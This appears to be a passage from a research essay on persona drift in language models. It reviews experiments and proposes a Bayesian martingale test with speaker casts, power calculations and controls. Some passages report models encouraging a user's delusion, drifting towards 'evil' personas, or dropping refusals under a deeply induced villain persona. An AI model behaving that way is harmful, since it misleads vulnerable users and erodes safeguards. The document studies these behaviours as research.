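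Reading is the clearest case, because the model wrote none of the text. Opinions moved towards the political position of the books, whether conservative or progressive. But many individual changes cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers, but the net movement was only 4.5 percentage points in each direction. *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng on AIhub, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained" on conservative philosophy. In the experiment the text was only in the model's context, so its parameters didn't change.

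Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences closest in topic to the questions. On a small set of conservative texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. This would happen if the model inferred a conservative speaker from the rest of the text and applied that speaker's views to subjects the text hardly mentions. Hiding the sentences had no consistent effect in other cases, so this result is only suggestive.

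Transcripts written by another model can also change how a chatbot presents itself. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models parts of a real 1,242-turn programming session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, giving low scores to those that claimed preferences instead of disclaiming them. For 17 of the 23 models, the score differed by at least 0.3 points from the score after meaningless filler of the same length. Among newer models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

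Ding and colleagues also followed the shift through 57 sessions. It was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and shrank a little afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. This looks like a response to the general kind of text rather than to evidence that builds up reply by reply. The average score also barely changed across 169 of the programs' own summaries of long sessions, which might have restored the default if the prior had regained its influence.

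The size of the effect depends heavily on which judge scores it. Across the 57 sessions, five judges from different companies gave average shifts that differed even in sign, although they ranked the models similarly. Ding and colleagues also didn't test how any of the 23 models drifts in a session it wrote itself, so the experiment leaves out the model's own contribution.

*Drift No More?* (2025) compares a model's predictions with those of a reference model given the same conversation. The gap between them appears to stay bounded as the conversation continues. This is further evidence that drift doesn't accumulate indefinitely, but it doesn't show that either model has stayed in character, because both could be drifting in the same way.

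### Keeping the user's words fixed

Persona drift in the same direction across conversations may come from something the users have in common, such as distress or a habit of answering warmth with more warmth, so the drift alone doesn't show whether the model is at fault. To isolate the model's contribution, a researcher has to keep the user's messages the same and change only the model's side.

Lu and colleagues replayed some troubling conversations while preventing the model's projection from falling below a set level, a method they call activation capping. In one of the original conversations, a user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen agreed. Given the same user messages in the replay, Qwen was more cautious and no longer encouraged the delusion. The user's messages alone had therefore not made the bad replies unavoidable. But capping changes how the network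 processes every token, including the user's, so the replay doesn't show how much the model's own earlier replies had contributed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks that a simulated user revealed piece by piece, such as a mathematics problem spread over several messages. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference in a smaller test, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text.

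The average effect is small, but it combines large effects in both directions. Removing the earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better. On tasks marked right or wrong, removing the replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of these reversals are probably noise. When the researchers repeated 60 of their strongest single-reply replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

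Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, applied the same idea to real chats. Replacing the assistant's past replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of the next answer, and removing them altogether lowered it only modestly. In one example, a user asked for one method of analysing data and later for a different one. The model carried over a setting from its earlier answer that didn't belong in the new method, but it wrote correct code when that answer was removed. Most of these tests used replies already in the chat logs, which usually came from other models, but a further test using each model's own replies gave similar results.

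These experiments show that earlier replies can influence later ones even when the user's words stay fixed. However, they measured answer quality, and a model can carry over a wrong setting without any change of character. Replays also don't capture how the model's replies affect what the user says next. For example, a warm reply may lead a user to confide in the model, and what the user confides may then move the model further from the Assistant. A replay that removes the warm reply still includes what the user confided.

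## How to tell the explanations apart

No published experiment seems to have tested the martingale property on a model's beliefs about who is speaking, though several come close. Kim and colleagues read a model's exact predictions as it added to its own text, but the text was a list of quiz answers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) track beliefs about personas. In both, the model's belief in a persona grew as researchers added examples of it to the context. The martingale property does not apply there, because the evidence came from outside the model.

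*Task Vector Geometry* also identifies the main obstacle, which is that nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over personas, so there is no exact posterior to compare its beliefs with. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using prompts to define the speakers and calculating how well the model predicts the text given each prompt.

### The cast and the starting belief

The proposed test would begin with perhaps five speakers, each defined by a prompt such as "You are a pirate captain". Given one of these prompts, the model assigns a probability to every word of a text, and the product of these probabilities is P(text | speaker). Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into an observer posterior, P(speaker | text).

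The speakers have to write differently. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as various personas, then asked the same model, with no persona, whether it had written them. It said yes with probability 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. If the speakers included both the Assistant and a librarian, telling them apart would therefore require long texts.

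G.'s results also show why the experimenter should calculate likelihoods instead of asking the model who wrote a text. When the model was told to be a pirate, its probability of claiming a dragon's summaries as its own was 0.97, and the probability was at least as high when it was told to be the dragon. These two figures add up to more than one, so they can't be the probabilities that each of two rival speakers wrote the text.

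Each speaker also needs a starting weight, and a wrong weight can look like drift. In the A/B example, suppose the model samples from a correct mixture with weight 0.6 on A, but the observer starts at 0.5. A marker then raises the observer's belief in A to 0.727 and any other word lowers it to 0.222, for an average of 0.525. Over a long text the average climbs to 0.60, even though the only error is in the observer's starting weight.

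To avoid this, the experimenter could generate several thousand continuations of about 20 words and choose the weights that make those texts most probable. At the best fit, the average posterior over these short texts equals the weights, and the experimenter can then test whether the average changes as the texts get longer. However, the fit hides any drift in the first 20 words. Kim and colleagues saw the most drift in roughly the first five answers, so the experimenter should report results for several fitting lengths.

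### Running the test

Every main run starts with the same opening, which any speaker in the cast could have written, such as "I've been thinking about what you asked me." The model continues it for perhaps 500 words without a persona prompt, at a temperature of 1 and without truncating the sampling distribution. A chat model in its usual format may start by assigning almost all the probability to the Assistant, so a base model leaves more room for the probabilities to move in either direction. The experimenter then compares each speaker's starting probability with its average posterior probability at the end of the runs.

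The number of runs depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the usual formula is:

runs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / shift)²

A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so detecting a shift of 0.05 takes at most about 784 runs. Testing five speakers at once gives five chances of a false alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% for each speaker raises the maximum to about 1,170 runs. Rare speakers need more runs because smaller shifts matter. For a villain whose probability starts at 0.05, the standard deviation is at most about 0.22, but detecting a rise to 0.06 still takes about 3,700 runs.

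A second set of runs would check the measurement. In each run, the experimenter picks a cast member at random according to the starting weights, has the model write the whole text with that member's prompt, and then scores the text as if the writer were unknown. The posterior averaged over these runs has to equal the starting weights, apart from chance. If it doesn't, the software or the scoring has a mistake.

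Late changes are harder to detect because the weights on a fixed cast become hard to shift as evidence accumulates. Suppose each word favours A over B by only 0.05 nats on average. After 200 words, the odds on A have grown by a factor of about 22,000. If the text then starts to read like B, it takes another 200 words of equally strong evidence to reverse that growth. The experimenter should therefore also score each block of 100 words separately, restarting from the original weights. In the A/B example, the average would be 0.60 for every block. In real prose, later text depends on earlier text, so the averages would be only approximately equal, and the second set of runs shows what to expect.

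### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Errors in individual runs can cancel out, leaving the average level. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a test that can detect many such errors. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

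In the A/B example, belief in A starts at 0.6, so uncertainty is 0.24. A marker raises belief to 0.8 and any other word lowers it to 0.3. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.18, so uncertainty also falls by 0.06 on average.

For a single step from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to:

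(2p − 1) × (p − p′)

If p′ averages p, this quantity averages zero. Its average is positive when beliefs tend to return towards one half and negative when they tend to move away from it.

Suppose a model double-counts each word it writes, while the observer counts each word once. After a marker, the model gives another marker a probability of 0.757 instead of 0.70. After any other word, it gives a marker 0.355 instead of 0.45. The observer's average belief in A after two words is 0.597, close to the original 0.600. But at the second word, the expected movement is 0.033 and the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.048. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 320 runs, while detecting the shift in the mean at the same step would take about 27,000.

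The test cannot detect drift in a step that starts from a belief of 0.5, because the formula gives zero whatever the next belief is. If every belief jumped from 0.5 to 0.75, movement would equal the fall in uncertainty even though the average had drifted. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular answer, so the experimenter needs the comparison of means as well.

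They recommend relying on the usual significance test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. A run that goes from 0.6 to certainty has an expected movement of 0.24, so 784 such runs would have an expected total of about 188.

Their result even allows a limited conclusion from one transcript. A Bayesian who starts at one half has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, so the total exceeds 5 in at most 5% of cases. A finer argument lowers this 5% threshold from 5 to about 2.07. A total above that is a sign that belief has swung back and forth too much.

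Noise in the measured beliefs can produce a false result. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, every step adds 0.005 to the expected movement. A hundred readings then add 0.5, which is twice the most that a Bayesian's true beliefs could move on average. Likelihoods from the prompts don't have this random error, but scores from a judge model usually do. An experimenter who uses a judge should therefore take readings once per page or turn instead of once per word.

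Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, propose corrections for this noise. They simulated an exact Bayesian, added errors to its beliefs, and found that both this test and the Martingale Score wrongly indicated overreaction. Their correction to the score relates each change in belief to the belief one step before the change began, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the change. A reading that is too high makes belief appear to rise and then fall, so for movement they estimate the noise from these reversals and subtract it. The corrected results for the simulated Bayesian were close to zero.

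Both corrections assume that errors average zero and don't carry over between readings. That assumption fails if a judge keeps misreading the same style. The correction for movement can also remove real overreaction, because a model that overreacts and then reverses itself produces the same pattern as noise. Even with the corrections, Akke and colleagues found that five language models overreacted to results when choosing experiments. Those results came from outside the models, so the finding doesn't show how the models respond to their own words.

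### Patterns and controls

Each explanation for a one-way change predicts a different pattern, and the experimenter can change one condition at a time to test it.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Label artefact | Labels or log-odds shift while the mean probability stays level | Average the probabilities themselves |
| Changing speakers | Belief about who is speaking now shifts, but belief in a fixed claim stays level | Add characters who change to the cast, and track a fixed claim such as who will be speaking at turn 50 |
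| Distorted sampling | Drift appears or grows at low temperature or with truncation | Repeat the runs at a temperature of 1 without truncation |
| Limited memory | The voice returns towards the starting mixture once early text is out of reach | Vary how much early text the model can see, keeping the length of the runs the same |
| Over-counted evidence | Runs settle too quickly, and the average moves against a strong favourite | Compare the model's next-word predictions with those of a correct update on the same text |
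| Reward training | The post-trained model drifts under an observer who expects the base model's speakers | Run the base and post-trained versions from the same opening, and score each text with both |
| User influence | Drift changes with the user's script and disappears when the model writes alone | Have the model write every turn from its own predictions, then add fixed user scripts |

The control for over-counting uses predictions because the average alone isn't enough to identify the fault. In the A/B example, a model that double counts gives a next-marker probability of 0.757 after one marker, instead of 0.70. With real speakers, the experimenter could find the cast weights that best match the model's next-word distribution at several points in a text. If the log-odds between those weights change twice as much as the likelihoods justify, the model is counting the evidence twice.

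A model may recognize its own words even when they are presented as someone else's, so relabeling them to see whether the model gives them less weight may not be a reliable test. In G.'s tests, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and human ones with a probability near zero.

Scoring with both versions matters for reward training, because the base model may estimate the likelihood of post-trained text poorly. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text under one persona and read it under the same persona or a different one. Its entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. If belief drifts when the base model supplies the likelihoods but stays level when the post-trained model does, training has probably changed the speakers' habits or starting weights. Drift under both would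 need another explanation, such as a reward for changing character partway through.

User influence can vary even between topics that sound harmless. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma drifted somewhat from the Assistant in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. For Llama, however, writing was the most stable topic. Testing either model with a single script could therefore give misleading results.

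### Who chooses the cast

The comparison of means tests whether the model's text matches a mixture of the researcher's speakers. A mismatch can cause drift even if the model is an exact Bayesian with a different list of speakers. Suppose the researcher's list contains only an assistant and a pirate, and the text turns into solemn poetry. Neither persona prompt predicts the poetry well, but belief still moves towards the one that predicts it better. The researcher can detect that the list lacks a poet, because the model without a persona prompt will give the text a much higher probability than the mixture does.

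No small cast will match exactly, and even a slight mismatch can produce drift. A Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005 nats over a whole text allows an average shift of up to 0.05. With enough runs, almost any cast would show statistically significant drift, so the size and direction of the shift matter more than its significance. Several people should choose casts before seeing the runs, because a shift towards the same kind of character under every cast would be much stronger evidence than a shift under one.

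A prompt may also fail to define a steady character. *THEATRON* (2026) had four models trade two stocks under three personas. With a plain persona prompt, their actions differed significantly from the no-persona baseline in all 24 comparisons, but the prompts didn't reliably produce a stable trading policy. Bayes' rule still works if "pirate" covers many different pirates, because the model still assigns every text a probability given the prompt. The result then applies to everything the model might write under that prompt, so the experimenter can't treat it as a result about one character.

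This is also why the experimenter shouldn't interpret a cast of "nurse" and "banker" as a description of real people. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that a model's text reflects what is plausible under the model and isn't a draw from a well-defined posterior over a human population.

### Likelihoods from the same network

The network under test also supplies the likelihoods, so its faults can affect the measurement. If the model overuses "arr" when told to be a pirate, this does no harm, because the likelihoods include the same overuse. It is a bigger problem if prompts lose their effect as the text gets longer. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that assigned characters became less distinct over long dialogues. If the pirate prompt and the assistant prompt give nearly the same predictions after 5,000 words, later text provides almost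 no evidence about the speaker. The observer's belief then barely changes, so the persona looks stable even if a human reader would notice that the voice had changed.

Repeating the prompt just before each block would keep the speakers distinct, but it would also change the likelihoods by changing the context. The experimenter could score the texts with and without the repeated prompts, then use the runs with known writers to see which method still identifies the writer late in a text.

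Likelihoods also reflect trivial differences in style. The 0.05 nats per word in the earlier example could come entirely from punctuation. A cast member who uses more exclamation marks might win most runs without any change in the trait that matters, such as hostility or flattery. Human readers or a separate classifier should therefore check a sample of the texts for that trait.

### Is there a speaker to measure?

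*Where is the Mind?* (2026) separates superficial roles from the deeper personas beneath them, and a prompt can induce a role without the persona. For example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, while a model with a deeply induced Voldemort persona doesn't. The two might write almost the same dialogue until they receive a harmful request, and a cast made from prompts could easily contain only the assistant playing a role. To study the deeper personas, an experimenter could fine-tune a copy of the model for each cast member and use the copies' probabilities instead of those from the prompted model.

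*Where is the Mind?* also describes the Assistant and an "evil" persona as basins that a model tends to reach and then stay in. An exact Bayesian can also reach a basin and stay there, so the experimenter would still need the comparison of means to tell whether a basin causes directional drift.

The Assistant may not be a single speaker either. Ko and Geiping describe an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training leaves the Assistant as an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training data. If so, a model that becomes more specific as it writes may be narrowing down many possible assistants. The experimenter could treat them all as one group, because the total probability of a fixed group of speakers is also a martingale, but would still have to decide which characters belong in it, including whether to count an assistant who turns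 mystical.

A companion test could measure the model's predictions for a trait without a cast of possible speakers. The experimenter would tell the model that it is reading separate posts by one anonymous person, in random order, and ask it to write more. Each post would begin with a mood label from a fixed list, so the experimenter could read the exact probability of every label before the model chose one, as Kim and colleagues did with quiz answers. If the order carries no information, the probability that the next post is hostile should stay the same on average as the model adds posts. The test's weakness is that a model might ignore the instruction about random order and write a story in which the person gradually becomes angrier.
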